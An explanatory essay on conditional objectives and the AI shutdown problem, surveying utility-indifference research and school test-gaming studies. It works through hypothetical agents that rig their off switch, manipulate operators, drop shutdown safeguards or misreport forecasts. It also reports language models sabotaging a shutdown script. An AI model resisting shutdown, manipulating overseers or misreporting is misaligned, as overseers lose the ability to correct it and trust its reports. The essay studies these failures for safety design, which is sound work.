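# Objectives defined by conditioning, and how optimizers exploit the conditioning event

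## Conditional objectives and the ways they can be gamed

A conditional objective counts only the cases in which a particular event happens, called the conditioning event, or C. For example, an AI may have to do as well as it can on the assumption that nobody presses its off switch. A question-answering system may be scored only on answers that no person reads. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) may learn to copy what other agents did in the episodes that ended in success. There are good reasons for each of these designs, but an AI that can influence the outcome can often influence C too. It can then score higher by changing when C happens, which cases fall under it, or what it indicates, while the outcomes people care about stay the same or get worse.

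People can also game a conditional objective. Suppose an education authority judges a school by the average mark of the pupils who sit a test. Five of the school's ten pupils would score 80 and the other five would score 40, so the average is 60 if all ten sit the test. If the head teacher excuses the five weaker pupils, the average rises to 80 without any pupil having learned more.

Real schools appear to do this. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, followed every pupil from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large Florida counties between 1991 and 1999, about 4.3 million pupil-years. In 1996–97 Florida introduced a new test and used the results to identify low-performing schools. Pupils in most disability categories did not count towards a school's result, so a school could remove a weak pupil from its average by reclassifying the pupil as disabled.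 Figlio and Getzler's statistical model gave each pupil a separate baseline, so the estimate came from children whose own classification changed around the time the test arrived, not from differences between children.

Before accounting for longer trends, Figlio and Getzler found that the test's introduction was associated with a rise of 5.6 percentage points in the chance of an exempt classification, against an average rate of 8.9 percent. That rise is too large to attribute entirely to the test, because exempt classifications had already climbed from 7.3 to 8.8 percent of pupils before it was introduced. Adding a time trend reduced the rise to 1.0 point for better-off pupils, with a further 3.9 points for pupils poor enough to qualify for free lunches, who tend to do worse on tests. The timing fits too, since the test first counted in fourth grade, and only the step from third to fourth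 grade, of the four year-to-year steps compared, showed a clear increase. The share of low-income pupils newly moved into an exempt category at that step rose from 3.3 to 3.8 percent, while the share among other pupils stayed at 1.9 percent.

A before-and-after comparison can always pick up something else that changed in the same years. Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, avoided much of this problem in Texas by comparing groups of pupils within the same school. Texas set separate pass-rate targets for White, Hispanic, Black and low-income pupils, so a school gained most by exempting pupils from whichever group was holding its rating down. In years when their group lagged, exemptions were up to 7 percent above the usual level for Hispanic pupils and up to 14 percent above it for Black pupils. Cullen and Reback describe the gaming as moderate, and they mention a cross-state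 comparison by Hanushek and Raymond that found no link between accountability policies and special-education rates. The gaming therefore appears to be real, but probably smaller than the large Florida number implies.

### Three objectives that look alike

To see exactly what goes wrong, write U for the quantity that matters (here, a pupil's mark) and a for the action under consideration. The conditional expectation of U given C is the average of U over the cases in which C happens:

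E[U | C; a] = Σ u · P(U = u | C; a), where P(U = u | C; a) = P(U = u and C; a) / P(C; a).

The sum runs over the possible values u. The division rescales the probabilities of the cases where C occurs so that they add up to one, and the average is undefined if C has probability zero. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper on machines that accept correction, uses the semicolon to separate C, which the average conditions on, from a, which only determines which set of probabilities applies.

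A designer might instead pay out U when C happens and nothing when it does not. With 1_C standing for a number that equals 1 if C happens and 0 otherwise, this joint form is

E[1_C U; a] = P(C; a) · E[U | C; a].

It differs from the conditional average only by the factor P(C; a), but the factor matters a good deal, as the marks will show.

The interventional form, E[U | do(C); a], comes from the study of cause and effect. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, compares seeing a barometer show a certain value with forcing the needle to that value by hand. Ordinary conditioning treats the two alike, but only the observed reading is evidence of a coming storm. Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines do(x) as an operation on a causal model that replaces the mechanism that normally determines a variable with the constant x and leaves every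 other mechanism alone. The variable still has its usual effects, but it no longer provides evidence about its usual causes. For the school, do(C) means putting every pupil at a desk with a test paper, even those the head teacher decided to excuse.

Here are the values of the three forms for the ten pupils, first using ordinary marks and then subtracting a pass mark of 50 from each mark, so that a strong pupil scores +30 and a weak one −10.

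| Objective | Ordinary marks: all sit | Ordinary marks: weak five excused | From pass mark: all sit | From pass mark: weak five excused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 60 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Joint | 60 | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Interventional | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |

Under the conditional form, the head teacher gains 20 points by excusing the weak pupils, wherever the scale starts. The score depends on which cases fall under C, not on how rare C becomes. If one action yields 10 for certain, and another gives C only a one-in-a-million chance of happening but yields 11 when it does, the conditional form ranks the second action higher.

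With the joint form, the zero of the utility scale, which designers sometimes choose for convenience, determines whether the agent seeks or avoids the conditioning event. The agent gains by making C more likely if the average of U within C is positive, and by making C less likely if that average is negative. An absent pupil contributes zero, so excusing anyone lowers the score when ordinary marks are used, but excusing the weak five raises it when marks are counted from the pass mark.

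Under the interventional form, the score stays the same however many pupils the head teacher excuses, because this form gives no credit for controlling who sits the test.

The choice between the three makes no difference in one situation, which designers have relied on heavily. Suppose a fair or biased coin decides C, nothing else influences the coin, and nothing else depends on it except through C. Then P(C; a) is the same number p for every action, so the joint form is p times the conditional form, and the two rank actions in the same order as long as p is above zero. Since only the coin causes C, learning that C happened reveals nothing about the rest of the world that could bear on U. Observing C and bringing it about therefore lead to the same expectations, E[U | C; a] = E[U | do(C); a], so all three forms rank actions in the same order.

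Half of that result holds under a weaker assumption. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event "unriggable" when no policy can change its probability, whatever has happened so far. They prove that for such an event, an agent that treats it as impossible behaves just like an agent that gets a fixed reward whenever it happens and its normal reward otherwise. The conditional and joint forms therefore rank policies the same way, but the interventional form can still differ. For example, a farmer might be deciding whether to tie down a greenhouse, with C the event that it rains tomorrow. The farmer can't affect the rain, but rain is still evidence of low pressure and wind. A farmer who conditions on rain therefore prepares for wind, while one who supposes do(rain) prepares for rain in otherwise ordinary weather.

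### Four exploits

Excusing weak pupils is an example of managing the news, which means raising the average conditional on C by making C happen mainly when things go well, without making things go better. The overall average is a weighted sum of the averages inside and outside C, which for the school is 60 = ½ · 80 + ½ · 40. Excusing the pupils who average 40 raises the counted average to 80, but the average over all pupils is still 60. An AI that assumes its off switch will stay unpressed can gain in the same way, by rigging the switch to be pressed whenever a coin lands the wrong way.

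Legislators have tried something close to the interventional remedy. After the years that Cullen and Reback studied, Texas began to count special-education pupils who took the test, and the federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required schools to test 95 percent of pupils in the tested grades. But the Act also set a target for each subgroup, including disabled pupils, and each target applied to a new conditional average. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would now have a reason to reverse their earlier behavior and add "ringers" to the disabled group, such as high-achieving children with mild dyslexia, to raise its average.

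In a different exploit, called steering, the agent acts to make C more or less likely because of what the C cases are worth. The joint form gives it an incentive to do this. Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of a robot at a concert venue that first decides who gets an "18 and over" wristband and later serves drinks. Half the people arriving are adults, and a person's looks suggest the right age group two times in three. The robot loses a point if it asks for identification, and loses a point if a human check, which happens one percent of the time, catches a wrong decision. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without.

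With only the door reward, the robot would band the people who look old enough, and with only the bar reward, it would serve exactly those with wristbands, which is what the owners want in both cases. When the two rewards are added together, the robot bands everybody. Banding by looks earns about 0.50 points per person, since only half of them can later buy a drink. Banding everyone earns 0.99, because the robot gets the bar reward nearly every time and is penalized at the door for only one person in two hundred. This happens because the reward for drinks is in joint form and the robot controls its conditioning event, the wristband. If the owners had scored the bar by its average over people with wristbands, the bar score would have been 1 per person under either policy, so it would not have rewarded the robot for handing out extra bands.

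An agent may also leave C alone and learn to tell when it holds. If only the C cases count, the agent can then do well in those and do anything elsewhere. Figlio and Getzler cite work by Figlio and Winicki reporting that Virginia schools under threat of sanctions changed their menus in test weeks to include more of the nutrients that boost short-term mental performance. The test day and the pupils stayed the same, but the lunches that week differed from those in the rest of the year.

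One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's repairs for the wristband robot works only if the robot cannot know in advance whom a human will check. Drinks count only for the people who are checked, with a point for serving an adult and a point off for serving a minor. The robot therefore has to treat everyone as though the check were coming, so it bands and serves only the people it believes are adults. If it could recognize the 99 percent who go unchecked, the reward would give it no guidance on how to treat them. The coin toss does not prevent this either. Its equivalence result covers which actions rank highest in the cases that count, and an agent that has seen the coin can choose separately for the cases that do not.

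The last exploit concerns events that people use as evidence. Employers value a pass in mathematics because, in the past, most pupils who passed knew some mathematics. A school that drills pupils on the exact content of the test can produce passes without that knowledge. A pass then becomes weaker evidence of knowledge, and the true value of E[knowledge | pass] falls, but the school benefits because the authority or employer keeps using the old value. In Texas, the average pass rate in mathematics rose between 1994 and 1998 from 71 to 90 percent for White pupils and from 41 to 73 percent for Black pupils. It is impossible to tell from the pass rates alone how much of the rise reflects better knowledge of mathematics. Cullen and Reback describe the evidence on whether such gains carry over to other exams as mixed.

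Moving to the interventional form would not help the employer. If a clerk stamps "pass" on every certificate, which is do(pass), the stamp is no longer evidence of what anyone knows. Interventions remove the incentive to manipulate the evidence C provides by discarding that evidence. This is fine when C is a nuisance, such as a switch or a random check, but useless when the reason for conditioning on C was that it was informative.

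### Acting for the sake of the news

The phrase "managing the news" comes from a dispute in decision theory about whether to choose actions for what they cause or for what they indicate. Evidential decision theory, as Gallow puts it in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, advises people to give themselves good news about the world. Causal decision theory advises them to improve the world they are in, though the two theories usually recommend the same action.

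Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which evidential and causal decision theory differ. A person can take a closed box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted both. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the average payoff is $990,000 given that the person takes only the closed box and $11,000 given that the person takes both. Under evidential decision theory, the person should therefore take only the closed box. Under causal decision theory, the person should take both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box and taking both always adds $1,000.

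David Lewis, in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), charged the evidential theory with "an irrational policy of managing the news" about things one cannot control. Under Lewis's own rule, the agent lists the hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on the choice, gives each the probability it had before the choice, and averages over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out several evidentialist replies, the bluntest of which is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Causal theorists respond that the problem rewards irrational people.

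Ellery Eells argued that the evidential theory, properly applied, also favors taking both boxes. The predictor's forecast and the person's choice both stem from the person's beliefs and desires. Someone who knows those beliefs and desires already has all the evidence about the forecast that the choice could provide, and so has no evidential reason to take only one box. Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents lack that self-knowledge, and that a theory of rational choice should cover them as well. Philosophers still disagree, and some, including Richard Jeffrey, prefer a theory without causal notions because it is simpler.

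Soares and colleagues noticed that a machine with a conditional objective behaves rather like an evidential agent. The comparison is sound but can mislead, because the head teacher causes the weak pupils to miss the test, whereas a person facing Newcomb's boxes has no influence over the forecast. A strict causal reasoner whose goal was the conditional average would also excuse the weak pupils, because doing so causes that average to rise. Giving a machine a causal decision theory without changing its goal would therefore not be enough. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might replace conditional reasoning, but to help, it would have to apply to C, inside the objective. The evidentialist's best reply, that people who take one box do get the million, also fails here, because the excused pupils know no more than they did before.

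### Maximizing an average and reporting one

So far the agent has been an optimizer: it compares actions and picks whichever gives the highest conditional average. Many AI systems do something that looks similar on paper. They learn from records what usually accompanies C, and report it or imitate it. A return-conditioned policy, for instance, takes the actions that appeared in its training data when the total reward was high. By Bayes' rule, the probability that such a model gives to an action is

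P(a | C) = P(C | a) · P(a) / P(C).

An action scores well here if it made C likely and if somebody was already in the habit of taking it.

In a hypothetical set of records from 100 schools, 90 schools teach in the ordinary way, and nine of those reach an average of 80. The other ten excuse their weak pupils from the test, and nine of those reach 80. A model of these records, conditioned on an average of 80, outputs "excuse weak pupils" half the time, since 9 of the 18 schools that reached 80 did so. An optimizer aiming for 80 with the same information excuses them every time. If it can find tricks that appear nowhere in the records, such as testing only the best pupil, it will try those too. A model that matches the records gives such tricks zero probability.

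That makes the reporting model safer, though people can still make mistakes if they treat its report as advice. The nine ordinary schools that reached 80 may already have had stronger pupils, so a school with a weaker intake has no reason to expect 80 from copying their timetable.

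## Making an AI indifferent to its off switch, from 2010

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it can do little for the goal once it is off. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, gives the example of a machine that makes paperclips. Even without an instinct for survival, the machine has a reason to avoid shutdown if it predicts that it will make fewer paperclips when it is off. Adding a shutdown routine to its code won't help for long if it can rewrite the code, because the same prediction gives it a reason to delete the routine.

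The obvious remedy is to make shutting down part of the goal. The designers write a normal utility function, U_N, which scores outcomes if nobody presses the button, and a second one, U_S, which rewards the machine for shutting down if somebody does. But the two scores then have to match. Suppose normal work scores 10, shutting down scores s, there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button, and the machine can jam the button, which lowers its score by 1. Jamming gives it 9 for certain, while leaving the button alone gives an average of ½ · 10 + ½ · s, so it jams the button if s is below 8. If s is above 10, it does best by getting itself shut down. Soares and colleagues point out that a machine unable to reach its own button might then do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

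The machine leaves the button alone if s is between 8 and 10. This safe range shrinks as the machine loses less by jamming, and if it loses nothing, only s = 10 works. Even a perfect match won't last, because a stroke of luck makes normal work worth more than shutdown, so the machine starts to protect itself, and a setback makes shutdown worth more. The designers need a balance that adjusts itself as the machine's prospects change.

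### Armstrong's correction and what it maximizes

The first proposal for such a balance was Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at any sign of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to do this, and people could stop it. Armstrong wanted a method that required people to be able to edit the AI's utility function, u, but not to understand it.

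The method uses a random event X, which comes out as 0 or 1, and which almost always sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1. Take any history E leading up to X. Let U(E₀) be the AI's average utility over the worlds that continue from that history with X = 0, and U(E₁) the average over those that continue with X = 1. In the X = 1 worlds, the AI's utility changes from u to

u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

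This subtracts what the AI could expect in that branch and adds what it could have expected in the other. Both branches now have the same average, and Armstrong proves that the probability that X = 1 doesn't affect the AI's decisions before X.

Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement for X so that its probability would stay constant, and because an AI that could rule out X = 0 in advance would have to divide zero by zero to calculate the correction. In hindsight, a more important benefit of the randomness was that X gave no information about anything else.

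An off switch isn't random in this way, since people press it for reasons. Soares and colleagues applied the method to a button in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action a, then observes whether someone has pressed the button, then takes a final action. Its utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

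By the time of the final action, the first action has already fixed f(a). Adding a fixed number to every option doesn't change which is best, so an agent that sees a press chooses whatever U_S ranks highest, and shuts down. That much works as intended. To see what happens at the first action, take the two cases separately. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects E[U_N | not pressed; a]. If somebody does, it expects

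E[U_S | pressed; a] + f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a],

because the two U_S terms cancel. Both cases have the same value, so weighting them by their probabilities changes nothing:

E[U; a] = P(not pressed; a) · E[U_N | not pressed; a] + P(pressed; a) · E[U_N | not pressed; a] = E[U_N | not pressed; a].

The agent therefore maximizes a conditional objective in which C is the event that the button stays unpressed. As intended, it won't give up anything just to change the probability of a press. But it judges every action only by the cases in which nobody presses the button, and it can influence which cases those are.

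### Pressing the button on bad news

Soares and colleagues show the result with a coin toss. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth nothing. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If it watches, heads and tails are equally likely among the cases where the button isn't pressed, so watching is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so building the arm is worth 10.

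The coin still lands tails half the time. When it does, the agent shuts down and receives 10 from f(a), because 10 is now the average over the unpressed cases. The same reasoning applies however unlikely the good outcome is, so the agent might take a wild gamble and arrange to be shut down unless the gamble succeeds. An agent that can't reach the button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press it. If the programmers were likely to press the button after what the agent considers good news, the agent would have a reason to change the programmers.

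Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, gave an example in which an AI makes paperclips by default and a button changes its goal to staples. Its score is half its average output of paperclips given that the button stays unpressed, plus half its average output of staples given that the button is pressed. The AI first receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, with each number equally likely. It then decides whether to press the button, and finally turns each unit into one paperclip or staple.

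If the AI's decision to press doesn't depend on its resources, both averages are 5.5, and so is the score. If it presses only when it has 10 units, the staple average is 10 and the paperclip average is the mean of 1 to 9, which is 5. The score rises to ½ · 10 + ½ · 5 = 7.5, although the AI still makes 5.5 objects on average. The score rises because having 10 units, which happens one time in ten, now gets a weight of one half. Pressing whenever it has 6 or more units wouldn't help, since the averages would be 8 and 3 and the score would again be 5.5. An AI that can randomize scores higher by pressing only a small fraction of the times it has 10 units. The paperclip average then rises back towards 5.5, and the score approaches 7.75.

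In one of Armstrong's examples, the AI influences people's choices rather than pressing anything itself. People will later decide whether the AI should pursue goal u or goal v, and each is equally likely. The AI also holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the AI can raise the value of the chosen goal to 1. If it loses, u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. The expected value is therefore 0.1 if people choose u and 0.55 if they choose v, so without a correction the AI would push people towards v.

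A correction that makes the payoff for v match the payoff for u removes that incentive, and the AI expects 0.1 either way. But if the AI can arrange for people to choose u exactly when the ticket wins, the average of u over the cases in which people choose it is 1. The correction raises the payoff for v to match, so the AI expects 1. Giving the two choices equal weights instead doesn't help much, because the same manipulation scores ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.75, against 0.325 for leaving people alone. The manipulation doesn't change the ticket's one-in-ten chance of winning, but people lose control of the decision that the correction was meant to protect.

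### Three repairs

All these tricks rely on a button that somebody or something can press for a reason. One repair, which Armstrong and Taylor worked through in an exchange about these examples, puts a random device between the button and its effect, so that each press has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. The agent chooses its policy assuming that the press will fail. The conditioning event is now the failure, which nothing else influences, much like Armstrong's original X. In the coin example, the arm still presses the button on tails, but the press fails, leaving the agent with tails. Building the arm is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5, the same as watching.

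Another of Taylor's examples shows that the compensation must be averaged over exactly the right cases. An AI builds a helper and goes to sleep. The helper receives 1 to 10 units of resources, and either turns them into paperclips or presses the button and makes 42 staples. The AI designs it to press the button if it gets 5 units or fewer. If the compensation is the average number of paperclips over the cases where the button isn't pressed, which is 8, the plan scores ½ · 8 + ½ · (42 − 42 + 8) = 8, compared with 5.5 for a helper that never presses. If the compensation is instead the average over cases where the helper presses the button and the press fails, which is 3, the plan scores ½ · 8 + ½ · 3 = 5.5, the same as a helper that never presses.

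Armstrong disliked one consequence of this repair. An agent that plans for a failed press is planning for a world in which people have just watched their off switch fail. They might try again, panic, or look for another way to stop the machine. The agent is indifferent to the press itself, but it may not be indifferent to their response, and it has reason to prepare for that.

Another repair replaces the condition with an intervention, so that the agent maximizes E[U_N | do(not pressed); a]. The arm may still swing if the coin lands tails, but the agent calculates as if the button stays unpressed, so the value is again 5. Taylor noted that the random failure is nearly equivalent to this intervention, since nothing in the model causes the failure.

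This repair has problems too. The Arbital article suggests that an agent reasoning this way might assign the real world a probability near zero, because it ignores the true correlation between the button and everything else. For example, if programmers press the button only when they find a fault, the agent doesn't treat a press as evidence of a fault.

Some ordinary learning algorithms already behave a little like the interventional version. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied agents that people sometimes interrupt, and found that Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, doesn't learn to avoid interruption. It values each situation by the best action available next, even if an interruption prevented that action. A related method, SARSA, uses the action the agent took instead, so it can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it, though a small change to the algorithm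 fixes this. Jan Leike and colleagues later found a similar difference in a simulated grid, where an agent based on Q-learning allowed shutdown and one trained with a different method, A2C, learned to resist it. According to Arbital, Q-learning is safe here only because it can't represent being interrupted, so a system that understood what an off switch does would lack that protection.

Armstrong also tried basing the goal on what people would have chosen if the AI had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. In the lottery example the trick then scores 0.3, slightly below the 0.325 for leaving people alone. But the AI's goal now depends on a hypothetical choice, not the real one. It may ignore an actual shutdown command if it predicts that people wouldn't have given the command had it done nothing. It also has no particular incentive to preserve people's ability to choose.

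The remaining repair pays the compensation when the AI's goal changes, using what is known by then. A commenter raised it again after Raemon (2025), in *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important*, shared material arguing that an off switch of this kind is very hard to design. The commenter replied that there was already a solution to the narrow problem of changing an AI's goal without giving it a reason to control the change, and that it was close to Armstrong's idea with a known adjustment. In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, his reward goes up by £10 to cover the extra 10 minutes.

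Bob gains nothing by having Alice press the button after a setback, because the calculation already includes the setback. Similarly, in the coin example, normal work is worth nothing once the coin has landed tails, so the compensation is nothing and the arm is worth 5. The commenter is right about this, provided that the calculation uses everything that influenced the press. Suppose the arm can detect how the coin landed but whoever calculates the compensation can't. On tails the agent then receives 5, the value of an unseen toss, and building the arm is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 5 = 7.5. This matters in practice, since people often press an off switch because of something the machine doesn't know.

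Armstrong also recognized that compensation based on an estimate gives the agent a reason to tamper with the estimate. If Bob can alter the map so that the cathedral appears to be two hours away, he gets £100 for a ten-minute delay when Alice presses the button, so he now very much wants her to press it.

### Nobody looks after the switch

The commenter acknowledged that Bob's indifference also gives him no reason to prepare for a change of destination. If a slightly slower route would keep him close to both landmarks in case Alice changes his destination, Bob won't spend even one extra second to take it, because the compensation will cover any delay.

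This means an AI won't sacrifice anything to keep its off switch useful. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose making the machines respond to a shutdown command lowers the project's value under U_N from 100 to 99, while leaving the command out makes a shutdown catastrophic, worth −1,000 under U_S instead of 0. If the agent leaves it out, the correction becomes f(a) = 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, so the agent expects −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 even if somebody presses the button. Including the command would give it only 99, so it leaves the command out. Their Theorem 6 shows that, in general, the agent takes the option that is better under U_N, however small the gain and however large the loss under U_S. Neither the random failure nor do(not pressed) changes this, because with either one the agent still chooses its first action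 only by how well normal work goes.

Taylor's causal version for two goals does better, because it gives shutdown a weight of its own. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write it as

E[U_N | do(not pressed); a] + E[U_S | do(pressed); a].

The agent prepares for both instructions but gets no credit for influencing which one comes. On the building site, including the shutdown command scores 99 + 0 = 99, and leaving it out scores 100 − 1,000 = −900. The agent now has good reason to include the command, and for the same reason it avoids building helpers that can't be shut down.

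The causal version doesn't account for whether people are in a position to give the right instruction. Carey and Everitt call a person vigilant if they request shutdown whenever letting the system continue would be worse. They prove that both kinds of indifference can produce a system that people can safely shut down, but the proof assumes that the system's best policy leaves people vigilant. In an example that shows why they need this assumption, an operator wants the system to shut down half the time and, if left alone, asks for shutdown in exactly those cases. Manipulating the operator earns the system a bonus on its normal task and sometimes stops the operator from asking. Agents with either kind of indifference manipulate the operator, who ends up with an average utility of −¼, worse than a shutdown would give.

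Both agents manipulate the operator to get the bonus, not to protect themselves, and they have no reason to avoid the side effect on the button. To rule this out, Carey and Everitt propose requiring the system to keep people vigilant, obey them, and make sure shutting it down does no harm. These requirements work by definition, but vigilance and harm both depend on what people really value. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who could specify those values exactly could simply tell the system to maximize them.

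### Bets on staying switched on

An agent that assumes nobody will press the button also accepts bad bets. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* gives the example of a bet that creates one paperclip if the button stays unpressed and destroys a million if somebody presses it. The agent from 2015 takes the bet even if somebody is very likely to press the button. Armstrong and Taylor's random-failure version has the same flaw and will bet at any odds that its goal will never change.

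The proof shows that no adjustment can remove this flaw while keeping full indifference. It uses two conditions that both seem reasonable. The first is that the agent bets sensibly, meaning that if two actions make the event equally likely, it prefers the one with the higher expected utility. The second is that the agent is weakly indifferent, meaning that if one action does better than another both when the event happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

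In the example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to which of them wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country they visit. The courier is also a skilled peacemaker and will probably persuade that country to surrender.

| Courier goes to, bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
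|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland, Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland, Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland, Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland, Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Sensible betting requires the agent to prefer the second row to the first. Weak indifference requires it to prefer the third row to the second, because 0.0 is greater than −0.1 and 1.0 is greater than 0.9. Sensible betting then requires it to prefer the fourth row to the third, and weak indifference requires it to prefer the first to the fourth. These preferences form a cycle, so any agent with consistent preferences must violate at least one of the conditions.

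The betting condition may not be desirable in every case. A commenter on the proof described an AI that could raise human intelligence either through careful studies or with a virus that also makes people love the AI. Both plans leave almost no chance of a shutdown, and the virus works faster, so an AI that bets sensibly would release the virus. The condition depends only on how likely people are to press the button, not on why they don't. This is a good objection to using the condition as a test of safety, but the agent that stakes a million paperclips against one is still making a serious mistake.

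### Giving up some preferences

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, found a similar difficulty without assuming that the agent maximizes a utility function. The first of three theorems is, roughly, that an agent which prefers its button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one which prefers it pressed will try to cause a press. The second suggests that a useful agent will usually have one of these preferences. Under the third, an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes accept a loss now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and more patient agents will accept larger losses.

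The second theorem is easiest to see with an agent that discovers facts. It might discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short run, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long run, and within each kind of run it prefers more facts. That gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or considers them exactly equal, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of those pairs, so it has a reason to care about the button in the other 30 or more.

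An agent has to violate at least one of the theorems' conditions to avoid their conclusions. Armstrong's correction violates the condition that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available, because it makes the value of shutdown depend on the agent's other prospects. Thornley sees some promise in this approach but prefers to give up completeness. The agent would then rank runs of the same length but have no preference between runs of different lengths. Lacking a preference between two runs is different from considering them equal. If two runs are equal, adding one fact to either makes it better than the other, but an agent with no preference between them still has none after the addition.

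Thornley and colleagues tested a way of training this into simple agents. In one small simulated grid, a run ended after four moves unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The agent played the same grid 64 times in a row but couldn't tell the runs apart, and it got less reward for coins in runs of a length it had already chosen often. The best policy under this reward is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as possible in the time available.

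The new agents learned roughly the intended behaviour. They pressed the delay button about half the time and took the best coin for whichever length they had chosen, while conventionally trained agents pressed it almost every time. The new agents needed few extra training runs, and eight other grids gave similar results. The standard reward divided each coin's value by the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length. In a further test, the team removed this division and varied the value of one coin. The agents then leaned towards short runs when that coin was worth 0.1 and towards long runs when it was worth 10. Their neutrality therefore relied on the designers knowing how much was achievable at each length, which is easy in a small grid and much harder elsewhere.

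### Could these agents manage the news?

An agent trained in this way does as well as it can given each length of run, and it also chooses the length. That makes the length a conditioning event under its control, so it might gain by basing the length on the resources it happens to receive. Suppose it receives 1 to 10 units, as in Taylor's example, and sees the number before choosing. Under one policy, it makes the run short only if it gets 1 unit, so short runs average 1 and long runs average 6. Under another, it makes the run long only if it gets 10, so short runs average 5 and long runs average 10. The second policy has a higher average for both lengths, although the overall average is 5.5 under either policy.

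An agent that prefers whatever does better within every length will choose the second policy, even if sorting loses one unit each time. The averages of 4 and 9 are still higher than 1 and 6, although the overall average falls to 4.5. The Northland example contains the same trap. An agent avoids it by weighting each length by how often it chooses that length, because the weighted sum is the overall average. Thornley and colleagues' measure of usefulness weights lengths this way, so when the achievable maximum is the same for both lengths, sorting luck can't improve it.

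Their training reward is harder to judge. It gives more reward for coins collected in runs of a length the agent has rarely chosen, so an agent that could see how lucky each run was might save the rarer length for its luckiest runs. Whether this would increase its total reward would depend on the size of the discount. The grid experiments can't test this, because every run in a series was identical and none was luckier than another. The proof that random choice is optimal also assumes that the agent can't tell the runs apart, which would be false if it could see its luck.

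A participant in the 2025 discussion raised a related difficulty. Incomplete preferences don't settle what an agent should do when its options are gambles over runs of different lengths. The agent needs a separate decision rule for those choices, and only some rules let people shut it down.

Other participants doubted that this line of work was very relevant to current AI, because Soares and colleagues assumed an agent that maximizes expected utility, and neither people nor language models behave much like one. Defenders answered that training for harder and longer tasks may make systems more like such an agent. The experiments they discussed did not clearly support either side. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, had found language models sabotaging a shutdown script to finish a set of math problems. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, reported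 that the behavior vanished when the prompt said that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing. A Palisade researcher replied that some models still interfered after such explicit instructions, and that moving the instructions from the user's message to the developer's, which models are supposed to give more weight, made the interference more common.

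## Forecasts conditional on a decision, from 2010

A system that only makes forecasts can still influence its conditioning event if people act on the forecasts, even though it can't press or jam a switch. Suppose a company can run project A, which has a 0.6 chance of success, or project B, which has a 0.1 chance. It asks an AI forecaster how likely each project is to succeed, and runs the one with the higher forecast. The company only sees how that project turns out, so it can grade only that forecast. The grade is 1 minus the squared error, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0.

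If the forecaster is honest, the company runs A, and the expected grade is 0.6 · (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 · (1 − 0.6²) = 0.76. If the forecaster instead reports 0.05 for A and an honest 0.1 for B, the company runs B. The expected grade rises to 0.91, while the company's chance of success drops from 60% to 10%. The false forecast about A doesn't lower the grade, because nobody finds out how A would have gone.

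The squared-error grade is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who can't influence which event people grade gets the best expected grade by being honest. But an honest forecast of p gets 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is lowest at even odds and highest near certainty. The forecaster therefore gains by steering the company towards whichever project is easier to predict, even if that project is almost certain to fail.

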